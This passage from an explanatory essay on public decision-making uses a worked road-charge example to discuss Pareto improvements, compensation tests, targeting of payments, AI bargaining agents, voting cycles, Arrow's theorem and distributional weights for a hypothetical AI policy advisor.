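A party might accept a 50% chance of wrecking everything if growth will be modest, but an 8% risk is enough to deter it if growth will be thousandfold. This argument doesn't assume that parties become satiated, but it does assume that a fight would put the growth at risk. If a fight only settles who gets the larger share, the size of the total again makes no difference to the choice.

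Growth also doesn't increase the supply of every good. *Evolutionary Considerations Against a Plastic Utopia* (2025), a blog post on Nick Bostrom's book *Deep Utopia*, gives the example of coming first in a contest, which only one person can do however rich everybody becomes. Drexler thinks high living standards would somewhat reduce rivalry over status, but calls the desire for power over others "problematic". *Coercive Cooperation* notes that its payoffs may leave out the joy of crushing an enemy.

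Finally, Drexler's definition includes the word "almost", so a future could fit it and leave 1% of the world's people, more than 80 million, worse off. That future might still be wonderful, but an advisor who described it as good for everyone would be creating a false consensus.

### Policies that pay for themselves

The best evidence that near-universal gains occur comes from policies governments have already tried. *A Unified Welfare Analysis of Government Policies* (Hendren and Sprung-Keyser, 2020) examined 133 changes to US taxes and spending over half a century. It divided each policy's value to its recipients by its net cost to the government, including later effects on tax revenue and welfare payments. A cash transfer that changes nobody's behaviour scores 1. If a policy brings in at least as much money as it costs, taxpayers as a group don't have to give anything up.

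Many investments in the health and education of low-income children passed this test. On average, four large expansions of children's health insurance returned $1.78 to the government for each dollar initially spent, mostly because the children later paid more tax and needed less support. Three of the four fully repaid their cost. Policies aimed at adults usually scored between 0.5 and 2, so somebody had to bear a net cost.

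Hendren and Sprung-Keyser call a self-financing policy a Pareto improvement on the assumption that every recipient values it. That assumption is reasonable when the policy only gives people more choices, but poor for some welfare reforms. States tested such reforms in 27 trials with more than 100,000 families, and the researchers still could not tell whether participants had gained or lost overall, because many programmes combined help in finding work with benefit cuts.

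The children repaid the money decades later, so the taxpayers who funded the programmes were partly different people from those who were repaid. Individual estimates can also be very uncertain. The 1981 cut in the top US income tax rate appears to have paid for itself, but the margin of error includes a score of 1, which is no better than handing out cash. An advisor can reasonably look for mutual gains in children's health and education first, but it should not assume that the next programme will repay its cost just because earlier ones did.

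### Tolls on some of the lanes

A second example is closer to the road charge. Suppose a highway has two lanes, each able to carry 40 vehicles a minute, but at rush hour queues and sudden lane changes cut this to 32, for a total of 64. The road authority then tolls one lane, varying the toll by time of day so that no queue forms and the lane carries its full 40. That leaves 24 vehicles a minute for the free lane, which therefore moves faster than before. Drivers in the free lane save time and pay nothing. Drivers in the toll lane could have used the faster free lane but chose not to, so they must be better off too.

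*Pareto improvements from Lexus Lanes* (Hall, 2018) showed that tolling some lanes of a highway can leave no driver worse off even before anyone spends the revenue, for example if drivers who place a high value on their time travel at the peak of rush hour. *Can Tolling Help Everyone?* (Hall, 2021) used survey and traffic data to estimate that tolling half the lanes would leave no driver worse off and would be worth up to $1,740 a year per road user. Hall's summary of the 2021 paper gives a larger gain of $2,400 for tolling every lane, but some drivers would then lose $2,390 a year. Keeping some lanes free gives up part of the total gain to protect people who cannot pay.

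Much depends on whether queues reduce how many vehicles a road can carry. Anderson and Davis, in *Two Empirical Tests of Hypercongestion*, looked for this effect at three highway bottlenecks in California and did not find it. If queues don't have this effect, a toll that thins traffic in one lane may push cars into the free lane. Hall acknowledged in 2020 that nobody yet knew whether a well-designed toll could raise the number of vehicles a lane carries. Existing toll lanes have mostly sped up the free lanes beside them, but mainly because the authorities built a new lane or opened an underused carpool lane. Those results don't show what would happen if a city converted an ordinary lane.

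Cook and Li (2024), in *Value Pricing or Lexus Lanes?*, studied toll lanes on a highway near Seattle, using toll records and a model of drivers' choices. In the model, charging tolls and returning the revenue to drivers left every income quartile better off on average than keeping all the lanes free, and the poorest quartile gained most. Yet drivers on one of the shortest routes together lost about $3,200 each morning, a loss that would not appear in a table that grouped drivers only by income.

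Tolling only some lanes is still a good example of searching more widely, because it is an alternative to charging everyone or charging no one. The road-charge city can't copy it directly, because its charge applies to everyone who drives into the centre, with no free lane across the boundary.

### Why apparent improvements fail

People may reject an option even when it seems to benefit everyone. Stiglitz chaired the US president's Council of Economic Advisers in the mid-1990s and was surprised by how often such proposals failed. Some succeeded, including inflation-protected government bonds and simpler pension rules for small firms. *The Private Uses of Public Interests* (Stiglitz, 1998) offers four explanations for the failures.

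Governments cannot bind their successors. The Clinton administration proposed letting private firms expand public hydroelectric dams and sell the extra electricity at market prices, while existing customers kept their current supply at the old, low price. These customers resisted because they feared the plan would draw attention to a hidden subsidy and a later government would abolish it. Dairy farmers had a similar reason to prefer high milk prices to direct payments, which are easier for voters to see and for politicians to cut.

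Bargaining can also destroy a deal that both sides would like. In the early 1990s, legal fees and related costs were consuming much of the money for cleaning up toxic waste under Superfund, a US programme. Environmentalists, businesses and insurers agreed on a reform, and a House committee approved it by 40 votes to 3. After the 1994 election, businesses held out for better terms from the new Congress, and the stalemate continued.

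Superfund also illustrates destructive competition. According to Stiglitz, Senate minority leader Robert Dole blocked the bill before that election to deny President Clinton a victory. One party can gain votes and seats only at the other's expense, even when the policy would benefit both parties' supporters.

The fourth explanation is uncertainty. People who can't tell how a complicated proposal will affect them have some reason to suspect an opponent who seems keen on it. An AI advisor that both sides trusted could help by explaining the proposal and answering questions.

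This is one insider's account of proposals he often helped design, so he may overrate them. For example, if customers expected future governments to build more hydroelectric capacity and sell them that electricity cheaply too, the hydroelectric plan took something away from them. It was an improvement for everyone only against a baseline that excluded those expectations. When people reject an offer that appears to benefit them, an advisor should ask them why before concluding that they have misunderstood it.

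### When to stop searching

Searching for a better option also helps some people and hurts others, because the city has no charge while it searches. Compared with adopting Buses, each month of searching costs a bus rider $25 and saves a driver with no alternative $12.50. People who expect to lose from a policy therefore have a reason to keep asking for more studies.

For this reason the city should set an end date before the search begins. The advisor should stop earlier if it can prove that no solution exists, as when two candidates want the same job and neither would accept anything else. Otherwise, it should try all four methods for every group that loses, and stop when it finishes or the date arrives. If a promising design turns up on the last day, the city can extend the search once, long enough to check the forecast with new data and ask the people affected whether the advisor missed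 any losses.

The advisor should then report the result plainly, listing the designs it tried and why each one failed. For the road charge, it could write, "We looked for a charge that would leave no group worse off and did not find one. The Exemptions option has the smallest losses. Under it, 35 of every 100 households would lose $10 a year and another 25 would lose $25 a year." It should not write that no such charge exists, because it has not proved that.

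## Check whether the losers can be compensated

Even if every design leaves some group worse off, a design can pass the compensation test. It passes if the people who gain could pay the people who lose in full and still be better off, whether or not they do pay. Economists call this the Kaldor–Hicks test, after Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks, who each published a version in 1939. Cost-benefit analysis usually applies the same idea by checking whether total benefits exceed total costs. The table applies the test to the road charge, with yearly totals per 100 households.

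| Option | Total gains | Total losses | Left over if gainers paid losers in full |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buses | $12,000 | $7,250 | $4,750 |
| Rebate | $9,250 | $5,000 | $4,250 |
| Exemptions | $2,000 | $975 | $1,025 |

All three options pass the compensation test. Under Buses, each of the 40 bus riders could pay about $181 of their $300 to the drivers, which would cover every driver's loss and leave each rider about $119 better off. But the test doesn't require anyone to make these payments, and a mayor who hears that Buses "passes the compensation test" could easily suppose that the drivers will receive some money.

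### Why the test does not require payment

Economists in the 1930s wanted to recommend policies without judging whether one person's gain mattered more than another's loss. Hicks (1939), in *The Foundations of Welfare Economics*, compared adding up different people's satisfactions to taking a temperature with many thermometers that work on different principles. The compensation test avoids this addition because each person only compares their own position before the policy with their position after the policy and the payment.

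Hicks thought that whether to compensate the losers was a separate question about distribution. People's interests conflict on that question, and he thought no principle would satisfy everyone. Kaldor took a similar view of free trade in grain, which made bread cheaper and landlords poorer. He thought that whether to compensate the landlords was a political question on which economists had no special authority.

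However, Hicks cared more about actually compensating losers than the test named after him suggests. He observed that past reforms had usually gone ahead without compensation and left behind "a roll of victims". He advised economists to consider each reform together with some way of compensating the losers, to count any damage the compensation did to production, and to approve the reform only if the whole package was good. He expected many reforms with small gains to fail this stricter test. An AI advisor that reports only the $4,750 surplus does half of what Hicks recommended.

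### Two options can each pass against the other

In 1941 the economist Tibor Scitovsky showed that a move from one situation to another can pass the test, and then the move back can pass it too. *Scitovsky Reversals and Practical Benefit-Cost Analysis* (Just, Schmitz and Zerbe, 2012) discusses a simple example, retold here with two farmers called Ann and Ben. Each would rather have one unit of wheat and one of cotton than two units of either crop.

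| Farmer | Before the project | After the project |
|---|---|---|
| Ann | 2 wheat | 1 wheat |
| Ben | 1 cotton | 2 cotton |

The project passes because Ben could give Ann one of his two units of cotton. She would then have one unit of each crop, which she prefers to her original two units of wheat, and he would be no worse off than before the project. But cancelling the project also passes. Ann would get her second unit of wheat back and could give it to Ben. He would then have one unit of each crop, which he prefers to two of cotton, and she would still have the one unit of wheat that the project left her.

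Just and colleagues argue that this rarely matters in practice. If the project doesn't change what people can produce, a reversal requires a good that somebody wants less of as they get richer. If the project does change what they can produce, it must make some combinations of goods possible and others impossible for a reversal to occur. The contradiction disappears if the gainers actually compensate the losers. In the example, Ben's compensation would leave Ann with one unit of each crop, so she would have no reason to go back.

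The road-charge table can't produce a reversal, because it gives each household a single dollar figure for each option. If Buses beats Rebate by $500 in total, Rebate cannot also beat Buses. Lozada (2021) identifies a different fault. Kaldor's version of the test can approve a change that makes everyone worse off, because the change can increase the total amount of goods but distribute them badly. Both faults arise because the test evaluates a possible distribution rather than the one the city actually gets.

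### Does everyone gain in the long run?

Amartya Sen objected in 1979 that it is hard to see why a policy counts as an improvement just because the gainers could compensate the losers. The losers are still worse off if the gainers don't pay, and if they do, the policy is a Pareto improvement and the compensation test is unnecessary.

Defenders of the test reply that people live through many policies, so someone who loses from a new road may gain from a new hospital. If each policy creates more gains than losses, everyone should gain overall over a lifetime. The economist Deirdre McCloskey asks whether a person would rather be born into a society that forbids every innovation that harms anybody and stays at an income of $3 a day, or one that allows innovation, perhaps with a generous safety net, and reaches $137 a day.

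For this reply to work, losses must fall on different people each time, a condition DeMartino examines in *Harming Irreparably*. Suppose a city adopts 100 policies during a resident's lifetime, and each gives $100 to 60% of residents and takes $100 from the other 40%. If the losers are chosen at random each time, the average resident ends up $2,000 ahead and only about 2% of residents lose overall. If the same 40% lose every time, each of them loses $10,000.

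DeMartino thinks the second pattern is closer to what happened in the United States, where investors and high earners gained from freer trade, then from freer finance and then from tax changes, while workers who lost their jobs to trade generally did not find new ones that paid as well. He supports this partly with evidence of rising inequality, which is weak on its own because inequality can rise while everyone gains. The evidence on displaced workers' wages is more relevant.

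The long-run reply also depends on the assumptions that no single loss is ruinous and that money can make up for every loss. DeMartino rejects both. Losing a job can damage a person's health, family and confidence, and lower prices will not repair that. He gives the case of a father whose child dies because a medicine became too expensive after deregulation. Hardly any father would feel that a payment left him no worse off. Offers of money can even reduce support for a project if residents see them as a bribe, and some communities have preferred a public amenity, such as a park, to money.

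The long-run argument is still a good reason not to give every loser a veto. Some losses are as small as $50, and a city that blocked every policy with a loser would do very little. But the argument depends on whether people who lose from one policy gain from others, which an advisor can check. If the drivers with no alternative also lost when the city cut the night buses and when it raised parking fees, the advisor should tell the mayor that these drivers have not yet received offsetting gains.

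### Paying people the city cannot identify

Suppose the city wants to compensate drivers under Buses. With perfect information, it would need $7,250 of the bus riders' $12,000 gain. But it knows only which households own a car, and those are the 60 driver households. Even if it could take the entire gain, it could pay each of them no more than $12,000 ÷ 60 = $200.

| Households | Number | Effect of Buses | Effect after a $200 payment |
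|---|---|---|---|
| Flexible drivers | 35 | −$100 | +$100 |
| Drivers with no alternative, smaller losses | 20 | −$50 | +$150 |
| Drivers with no alternative, larger losses | 5 | −$550 | −$350 |

The bus riders now gain nothing, 55 households have received more than they lost, and the five who most needed the money are still $350 a year worse off. If the city could identify the 25 drivers with no alternative but could not tell the five from the other 20, it would have to pay all 25 drivers $550 each to be sure of covering everyone. That would cost $13,750, more than the whole gain.

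The city could use its record of who paid the charge to measure losses better, but if it refunded every payment, drivers would have no reason to travel differently and the roads would fill up again. It could also ask drivers how much they lose, but they would have a reason to exaggerate.

### Sallee's test of whether full compensation is possible

*Pigou Creates Losers* (Sallee 2019) examines how hard it is to compensate everyone who loses from Pigouvian taxes, which make people pay for harm they cause others. A government can return the revenue, but it has to base each household's payment on things it can observe, such as income, family size and location, so the payments will be too high for some households and too low for others.

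Let *c* be a household's loss from the tax, before any benefit from the reduced harm, and *T* the payment it receives. The difference between them is the targeting error. Let *g* be the average benefit per household from the reduced harm, such as cleaner air, and *d* the average amount by which losses exceed the revenue available for payments. Sallee proves that making everyone better off is impossible if

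average of |*c* − *T*| > 2*g* − *d*.

A case with two households shows where the 2 comes from. Suppose a tax costs one household $140 and the other $60, and the government returns the $200 equally, $100 to each. The first household is $40 short and the second is $40 ahead, so the average error is $40. The first household avoids a loss only if cleaner air is worth at least $40 to it. Even if all the benefit went to that household, the average benefit would have to be at least $20, which is half the average error.

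The condition therefore assumes that the benefits go to exactly the households that the payments don't fully compensate. If a policy fails the condition even then, those payments cannot make everyone better off. A policy that meets the condition may still leave some households worse off, because the benefits may go to other people.

Sallee then applied the condition to a tax of 10 cents a gallon on motor fuel, using spending reported by 197,668 US households between 1996 and 2016. The tax cost the average household $91 a year and raised $90. The benefit from lower carbon emissions, valued at $40 a ton, was $8.30 per household. To meet the condition, the government would therefore have to predict each household's loss to within about $16 on average.

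Payments could not closely match the losses. Family structure, location and income together explained only about 36% of the variation in losses, and payments based on them missed by about $44 on average. Adding the number of vehicles and spending on home energy reduced the error to about $40, but payments that rise with each extra car would encourage people to own more cars. A machine-learning method that could choose from 3,352 variables, mostly combinations of the same basic facts, still missed by $43.

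With payments based on family structure, location and income, 37% of households still lost. Equal payments to every household left a similar percentage losing, with larger losses on average. The result depends on how much good the tax does, as the next table shows. The price response is the percentage fall in fuel use when the price rises by 1%.

| Benefit from each gallon saved | Price response | Households that lose |
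|---|---|---|
| $0.31 | 0.4% | 37% |
| $2 | 0.4% | 15.5% |
| $2 | 0.6% | 9.7% |
| $2 | 0.8% | 6.2% |

The $2 figure includes harms such as accidents and congestion, and Sallee regards the last row as a limit of what is possible, not a realistic estimate. Households reported their own spending, for at most a year, so some of the unpredictable variation may be survey error, which would make the 37% too high. But that error would have to be very large for the claim that everyone gains to hold, because the average miss is almost three times what the condition allows.

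People who lose from taxes on other goods look no easier to compensate. The same kinds of facts predicted electricity spending a little less well than fuel spending, and explained only about 13% of the variation in alcohol spending and 5% in tobacco spending. Sallee thinks compensation is more feasible where the people who pay also get most of the benefit, as with some highway tolls, or where a government can base payments on past consumption, which people can no longer change. Payments could also depend on something closely related to fuel use that responds little to the tax, such as commuting distance. Using such a measure helps if it reduces the average targeting error by more than twice as much as it reduces the average benefit.

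Sallee suggests winning political support for the tax by including a household's state in the payment formula, so that no senator represents a state that loses on average. An advisor should be careful with this suggestion. It may help to pass the tax, but many households in every state still lose, and a table of state averages would not show them.

Sallee's finding rules out only the promise that the revenue can fully compensate everyone. Sallee doesn't conclude that governments should drop these taxes. Someone who wants to raise total welfare has no special reason to protect every household's current position, and may accept small losses for a large common benefit.

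### What happened to one promise of compensation

The United States has long promised to compensate people who lose from trade. In 1962, the law that allowed President Kennedy to cut tariffs also created Trade Adjustment Assistance, which offered income support and retraining to workers who lost their jobs to imports. Workers had to show that tariff cuts were a major cause of the extra imports, and the government approved no petitions until late 1969. Congress relaxed the rules in 1974.

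Trade Adjustment Assistance remained small next to the losses from trade. In *The China Syndrome* (2013), the economists David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson compared parts of the United States that faced more and less competition from Chinese imports. For every additional $1,000 of imports per worker, yearly household wage income fell by about $549 per adult, while government payments of all kinds rose by about $58 per person. Less than $1 of the $58 came from Trade Adjustment Assistance. Most came from medical, retirement and disability benefits, which Congress had not designed for people hurt by trade.

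The workers whom the programme did reach seem to have benefited. Benjamin Hyman's *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?* (2018) compared similar workers who were accepted or refused partly by luck, because some government investigators approved more petitions than others. Those who got help earned about $50,000 more over the next ten years. So the programme's main failure was its limited coverage. The owner of a diner beside a closed factory, for example, could lose most of their customers and have no claim. In July 2022 the programme stopped accepting new groups of workers because Congress had let its authorisation lapse.

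### Let AI agents bargain over the losses

If governments can't find the losers, AI might help them come forward. In *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, Seb Krier proposes giving everyone an AI agent that knows their preferences and bargains for them. Krier works on policy at Google DeepMind but wrote the essay in a personal capacity. The title refers to the economist Ronald Coase, who argued that a polluter and a neighbour could settle their dispute by private agreement if bargaining were cheap. Bargaining is usually expensive because somebody has to find everyone affected, negotiate with them and enforce the deal.

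In one of Krier's examples, a family has a child with asthma, so their agent sets a high price for diesel trucks to use their street. A delivery truck's agent then either pays the family and their neighbours or chooses another route. If a neighbour in labour needs to reach the hospital, the agents drop the price at once. Krier also describes a London neighbourhood that annoyed taxi drivers by closing its roads to cars at certain times, and suggests that taxis could have paid a fee to cut through.

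In the road-charge city, such agents could fix two problems. The five drivers who lose $550 would no longer depend on an analyst to notice them, because their own agents would make the claim, and arranging the payments would cost almost nothing. But the agents' claims could be false. Sallee points out that private bargaining suffers from the same lack of information as government payments, and that people can leave others to pay for a benefit they all share. For example, a bus rider's agent could report that the rider doesn't care about the new buses, so that the rider gets them for free.

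If a deal needs everyone's consent, one person can hold out for an absurd price. Krier proposes a bargaining club in which each member privately enters the lowest payment they would accept. Software turns these figures into a single take-it-or-leave-it offer that pays every member the same price. A member who exaggerates their minimum risks losing the deal and won't necessarily be paid more.

This would work poorly for Buses. A common price that satisfied all 60 driver households would have to be at least $550 each, or $33,000 in total, but the bus riders gain only $12,000, so the deal would fail even if everybody told the truth. Paying each household its own figure would take only $7,250 but would again give households a reason to exaggerate. Krier also suggests charging people a percentage of the price they claim, to make inflated claims expensive. But at 10%, a driver who honestly reported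 a $550 loss would pay $55 a year, and one with a $50 loss would pay $5.

Before anyone can bargain, somebody has to decide whether drivers have a right to enter the centre or residents have a right to quiet streets. Krier calls this a constitutional choice. He would start from the rights that centuries of law have established and leave changes to democratic politics, which he thinks agents could improve by representing citizens' views in more detail. This is reasonable, but it leaves the hardest part of the road-charge dispute with the council.

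Wealth can also make the outcome depend on who starts with the right, because people can't offer money they don't have. Suppose a night-shift driver would want $550 to give up driving into the centre but could afford only $200 to buy permission, and residents value the quieter street at $300. The driver keeps driving if the right starts with the driver, because the residents won't pay $550, but has to stop if it starts with the residents, because the driver can't pay $300.

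Krier acknowledges this effect and gives the example of a poor farmer who sells pollution rights cheaply because he needs cash. He proposes publicly funding basic agents, forming coalitions that let thousands of poorer residents bargain together, and deciding questions such as the character of a neighbourhood by equal votes instead of money. Coalitions and votes would help. A publicly funded agent would negotiate better for the driver, but the driver would still have only $200 to bargain with.

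Compensation may not last if governments cannot bind themselves to keep paying it. A later government could cancel the deal, as with the hydroelectric plan that Stiglitz described, and the next council could stop paying the five drivers. Krier calls this a tricky challenge and replies that public records of each deal, along with automated audits, would make cheating more embarrassing and damaging for a government. Those measures may deter secret favours, but they do much less to stop a council that openly votes to end the payments to save money, as the lapse of Trade Adjustment Assistance illustrates.

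Krier expects people to use such agents first for small matters, such as an office thermostat or household chores. He wants the state to keep enforcing contracts and forbidding catastrophic risks that no payment could cover. The idea is most convincing for small, frequent dealings between a few parties, as in the example of the truck and the street. A city-wide charge affects thousands of parties, and nobody else can fully check what most of them say they would lose.

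### What the advisor should state

An advisor that mentions compensation should make clear whether the losers will be paid or only could be. If they will be, it should say who will provide the money and whether a law, a contract or only an announcement commits them to it. It should also give the dates payments start and end, and say who could cancel them, how many losers would be left short, and by how much. If money cannot repair a loss, such as serious damage to someone's health, the advisor should describe that loss separately instead of offsetting it with a payment.

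For Buses, the AI advisor could write, "The gains are large enough to cover all the losses, but the proposal includes no compensation. If the city took everything bus riders gain and shared it equally among households with a car, five of every 100 households would still lose $350 a year. A later council could also stop the payments." The table should keep showing the drivers' full losses until somebody commits to paying compensation.

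## Rank the options and show which value judgement decides

An advisor can rank the three road charges by several reasonable rules, which don't all put the same charge first. The table applies three of these rules to the yearly figures per 100 households.

| Option | Total gains minus total losses | Households that gain | Largest average loss in any group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buses | $4,750 | 40 | $150 |
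| Rebate | $4,250 | 75 | $200 |
| Exemptions | $1,025 | 40 | $25 |

Buses has the largest total gain, Rebate has the most gainers, and Exemptions has the smallest worst loss. The fourth option, No charge, has no losses, so a city that chose the smallest worst loss among all four would keep the status quo, as it would in almost every other decision.

Each rule contains a value judgement. Adding up dollars assumes that a dollar matters equally whoever gets it. Counting gainers treats a household that gains $1 the same as one that gains $300. Looking only at the worst loss would favour Exemptions over Buses even if Buses gave every bus rider $30,000 a year.

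The baseline can also change which option ranks first. Suppose the city already had Rebate. Switching to Buses would then benefit 65 households, made up of bus riders and drivers with no alternative, while switching to Exemptions or No charge would benefit only 25. Buses would now rank first under the rule that counts gainers. It ranks first from either starting point under the rule that adds up dollars.

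An advisor that simply writes "Buses is the best option" has already chosen a rule, and the mayor may not notice.

### Majority voting can go in a circle

The city could try to avoid choosing a rule by letting households vote. Suppose each household votes for whichever charge is better for its group on average.

| Group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bus riders (40) | Buses | Rebate | Exemptions |
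| Flexible drivers (35) | Rebate | Exemptions | Buses |
| Drivers with no alternative (25) | Exemptions | Buses | Rebate |

Buses beats Rebate by 65 votes to 35, Rebate beats Exemptions by 75 to 25, and Exemptions beats Buses by 60 to 40. The majority's preferences form a cycle, even though every household ranks the options consistently. The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, described this kind of cycle in 1785.

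Even with No charge on the ballot, each of the four options loses to at least one other. No charge beats Buses and Exemptions by 60 to 40 but loses to Rebate by 75 to 25.

Whoever sets the order of the votes can therefore choose the winner. If the council first votes between Buses and Rebate and then puts the winner against Exemptions, Exemptions wins. If it starts with Rebate and Exemptions, Buses wins, and if it starts with Exemptions and Buses, Rebate wins. An AI advisor that compares options two at a time and drops the loser has the same problem, and its user may never learn which pair it compared first.

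### Arrow's theorem

In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow asked whether any other way of combining people's rankings would work better. Earlier writers had studied voting methods one by one. Arrow instead set out conditions that a good method should meet and proved that no method meets them all.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) gives the exact result for procedures that combine people's rankings of the options, which may include ties, into a collective ranking. If there are more than two options and a finite number of people (at least two), no such procedure satisfies all five conditions in the next table. For each condition, the last column gives a rule that breaks only that one.

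| Condition | What it requires | A rule that breaks only this condition |
|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted domain | The procedure works whatever rankings people have | Majority voting, used only where it produces no cycle |
| Social ordering | The result is always a consistent ranking, perhaps with ties | Majority voting between every pair of options |
| Weak Pareto | If everyone strictly prefers one option to another, so does the collective ranking | A fixed ranking that ignores what people want |
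| Nondictatorship | There is no person whose strict preferences the collective ranking always follows, whatever the others prefer | Adopting the mayor's own ranking |
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | The collective ranking of two options depends only on how people rank those two | Giving points for first, second and third place |

The independence condition is the hardest to grasp and the most disputed. Suppose the city gives each charge two points for every household that ranks it first and one point for every household that ranks it second, a method named after Jean-Charles de Borda. Rebate wins with 110 points, against 105 for Buses and 85 for Exemptions. If six bus riders then move Rebate from second place to last, Rebate falls to 104 points and Buses wins, although nobody has changed their mind about whether Buses is better than Rebate.

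Those six bus riders might be lying about their second choice to help their first. When critics raised this problem, Borda is said to have replied that his method was for honest people. But the independence condition also excludes information many people would consider relevant. A household that ranks Exemptions between Buses and Rebate may care more about the difference between Buses and Rebate than a household that ranks them next to each other, and a procedure that satisfies independence cannot take this into account.

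Arrow called his conditions value judgements, and a city that gives one up is making a value judgement too. Some attempts to weaken them gain very little. For example, a city could require consistency for strict collective preferences but not for ties. The philosopher Allan Gibbard showed that, if the other conditions hold, every remaining rule gives some group its way when all its members agree, and gives each member a veto. If that group is the whole city, all four road-charge options tie, because every switch between them makes somebody worse off.

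### What the theorem leaves open

Arrow's theorem shows that no procedure that uses only rankings can meet all five conditions for every possible set of rankings. It applies to AI advisors and councils alike, and it also bears on software that collects residents' votes and on training methods that combine many people's preferences in one AI model. A more intelligent advisor cannot get around it, because the proof covers every procedure limited to this information.

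But it doesn't show that every vote produces a cycle or that all methods are equally bad. With only two options, majority voting meets all the conditions. It also works with more options when people's preferences follow certain patterns. Suppose the city had already decided how to spend the revenue and only had to set the charge at $5, $10 or $15. If each voter has a favourite amount and likes the others less the further they are from it in either direction, majority voting among an odd number of voters always produces a consistent ranking. The economist Duncan Black proved this in 1948 and showed that the winner is the middle voter's favourite.

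The choice between Buses, Rebate and Exemptions is mainly about who gets the money, so it doesn't follow this pattern. Sen (1999), in *The Possibility of Social Choice*, compares such decisions to dividing a cake. If every voter wants a bigger slice, a majority can nearly always agree to take some from the rest. Most decisions where an advisor must weigh gainers against losers are partly of this kind, so cycles are a greater danger than in a vote on, say, the speed limit.

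People can also give more information than a ranking. Suppose households grade each charge as good, acceptable or bad, and the city compares the median grades. If they call a gain of at least $100 good, a loss of at least $100 bad and anything in between acceptable, the median grade is good for Rebate, acceptable for Exemptions and bad for Buses. This method avoids the impossibility, and Arrow acknowledged in a 2012 interview that his theorem had not covered it. But it works only if people use the words in the same way. If bus riders called only gains above $200 good, Rebate's median grade would drop to acceptable and tie with that of Exemptions, even though nobody's gains or losses had changed.

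### Compare people's gains and losses

Like Kaldor and Hicks, Arrow avoided comparing one person's welfare with another's. Sen, who won the 1998 Nobel Prize in economics partly for work on this problem, argues that such comparisons are the main thing missing from Arrow's framework.

Knowing how strongly each person feels isn't enough to rank the options. Suppose a bus rider says the step from Exemptions to Buses matters five times as much to her as the step from No charge to Exemptions, and a driver gives a similar ratio for his own losses. Nobody can tell from these ratios whether her gain is larger than his loss. Sen proved that Arrow's impossibility remains if a procedure uses such ratios without comparing one person's gains and losses with another's.

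An advisor that can judge only who is worse off than whom, and not by how much, could still rank options by how well off the worst-off person is under each. This is close to a principle that the philosopher John Rawls defended. It differs from choosing the option that makes the largest individual loss as small as possible, because a surgeon who loses $550 a year may still be better off than a cleaner who gains $50.

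The comparisons can also be incomplete. Sen points out that we can be sure Nero gained less from the burning of Rome than the other Romans together lost, even if we can't measure anyone's welfare exactly. Similarly, an advisor may only need to know that a dollar matters somewhat more to one group than to another.

The advisor still has to decide what to compare, and asking people how satisfied they are can be misleading. In a 1944 survey in Bengal, after a famine, widows hardly ever reported being in indifferent health, while widowers complained of it a great deal. Sen uses cases like this to argue that people deprived for a long time may stop expecting anything better. He prefers to compare what people are able to do. For the drivers with no alternative, that would include whether they can still get to a night shift, as well as how annoyed they are about the charge.

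This approach requires a judgement that some people will reject. If comparisons of welfare are only opinions, the city needs a way to combine its residents' conflicting opinions, which is another problem of social choice. Sen thinks some comparisons have a firmer factual basis, since some people really are more miserable than others. This is plausible, but it doesn't settle how much the city should give up to help those who are worse off. Two councillors can agree that night-shift workers are worse off than bus riders and still disagree about whether $1 for a night-shift worker is worth as much as $1.50 or $3 for a bus rider.

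### Test how much the weights matter

An advisor can find out whether that disagreement matters. Let *w* be the distributional weight for drivers with no alternative, so that a dollar gained or lost by one of them counts as much as *w* dollars to anyone else. The weighted totals per 100 households are then

Buses: 8,500 − 3,750*w*

Rebate: 9,250 − 5,000*w*

Exemptions: 1,650 − 625*w*

No charge: 0.

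In the formula for Buses, for example, 8,500 is the bus riders' gain of $12,000 minus the flexible drivers' loss of $3,500, and 3,750 is the total loss of the 25 drivers with no alternative. Comparing the formulas shows which option ranks first at each weight.

| Weight on drivers with no alternative | Leading option |
|---|---|
| Below 0.6 | Rebate |
| 0.6 to 2.19 | Buses |
| 2.19 to 2.64 | Exemptions |
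| Above 2.64 | No charge |

The mayor therefore doesn't need an exact weight. If everyone on the council thinks a dollar to these drivers should count between one and two times as much as a dollar to others, they can disagree about the exact weight and still choose Buses. This applies Sen's point about incomplete comparisons.

Economists often derive weights from income. A common formula is

*w* = (income of the other households ÷ income of this group)<sup>*η*</sup>,

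where *η* (the Greek letter eta) says how quickly an extra dollar loses value as people get richer. If *η* is 0, a dollar counts the same for everyone. If it is 1, a dollar counts twice as much for a household with half the income. Suppose the drivers with no alternative have half the income of the other households, so that *w* = 2<sup>*η*</sup>. The next table gives the weighted totals, rounded to the nearest $10.

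| *η* | *w* | Buses | Rebate | Exemptions | Leading option |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | $1,000 | −$750 | $400 | Buses |
| 1.3 | 2.46 | −$730 | −$3,060 | $110 | Exemptions |
| 1.5 | 2.83 | −$2,110 | −$4,890 | −$120 | No charge |

All three values of *η* are within the range that economists commonly use, and each leads to a different policy. An advisor that used 1.3 without mentioning it would in effect have made the decision for the city. Even with the unweighted figures, which British officials must also show, a minister could not tell how close the result is to changing.

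The ranking also depends on the income figure, so the council should find out what the drivers with no alternative earn before it debates *η*. If they have 60% of the other households' income instead of half, the three values of *η* give weights of 1.67, 1.94 and 2.15, and Buses leads at all three. If they have twice the other households' income, an *η* of 1 gives a weight of 0.5 and Rebate leads.

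The ranking also depends on the forecasts. When *η* is 1.3, Exemptions leads No charge by only $110 per 100 households. No charge would lead if Exemptions cost each driver with no alternative $27 a year instead of $25. Hardly any traffic forecast is accurate to within $2 a year, so at that weight the advisor should describe the two options as too close to call.

Group weights also hide the five drivers who lose $550 each under Buses, because the weighted total depends only on their group's average loss. A council that cares about very large losses would have to give the five their own weight or limit what any household may lose.

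### When everyone's preference conflicts with a right

Weights cannot resolve every conflict. Sen (1970), in *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal*, showed that the weak Pareto condition can conflict with even a very modest right to run one's own life. This condition looks like the safest of Arrow's five, since it only requires the collective ranking to follow a preference that everybody shares. The right Sen had in mind covers choices such as whether to sleep on one's back or belly, which should be up to the person even if most of the community has a view.

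His best-known example involves two men and a single copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*, a novel once notorious for its sex scenes. Econlib's *Lady Chatterley's Lover or the Poverty of Social Choice* calls the men Mr. Prude and Mr. Lewd. Prude's first choice is for nobody to read the book, his second is to read it himself, and his last is for Lewd to read it. Lewd's first choice is for Prude to have to read it, his second is to read it himself, and his last is for nobody to read it.

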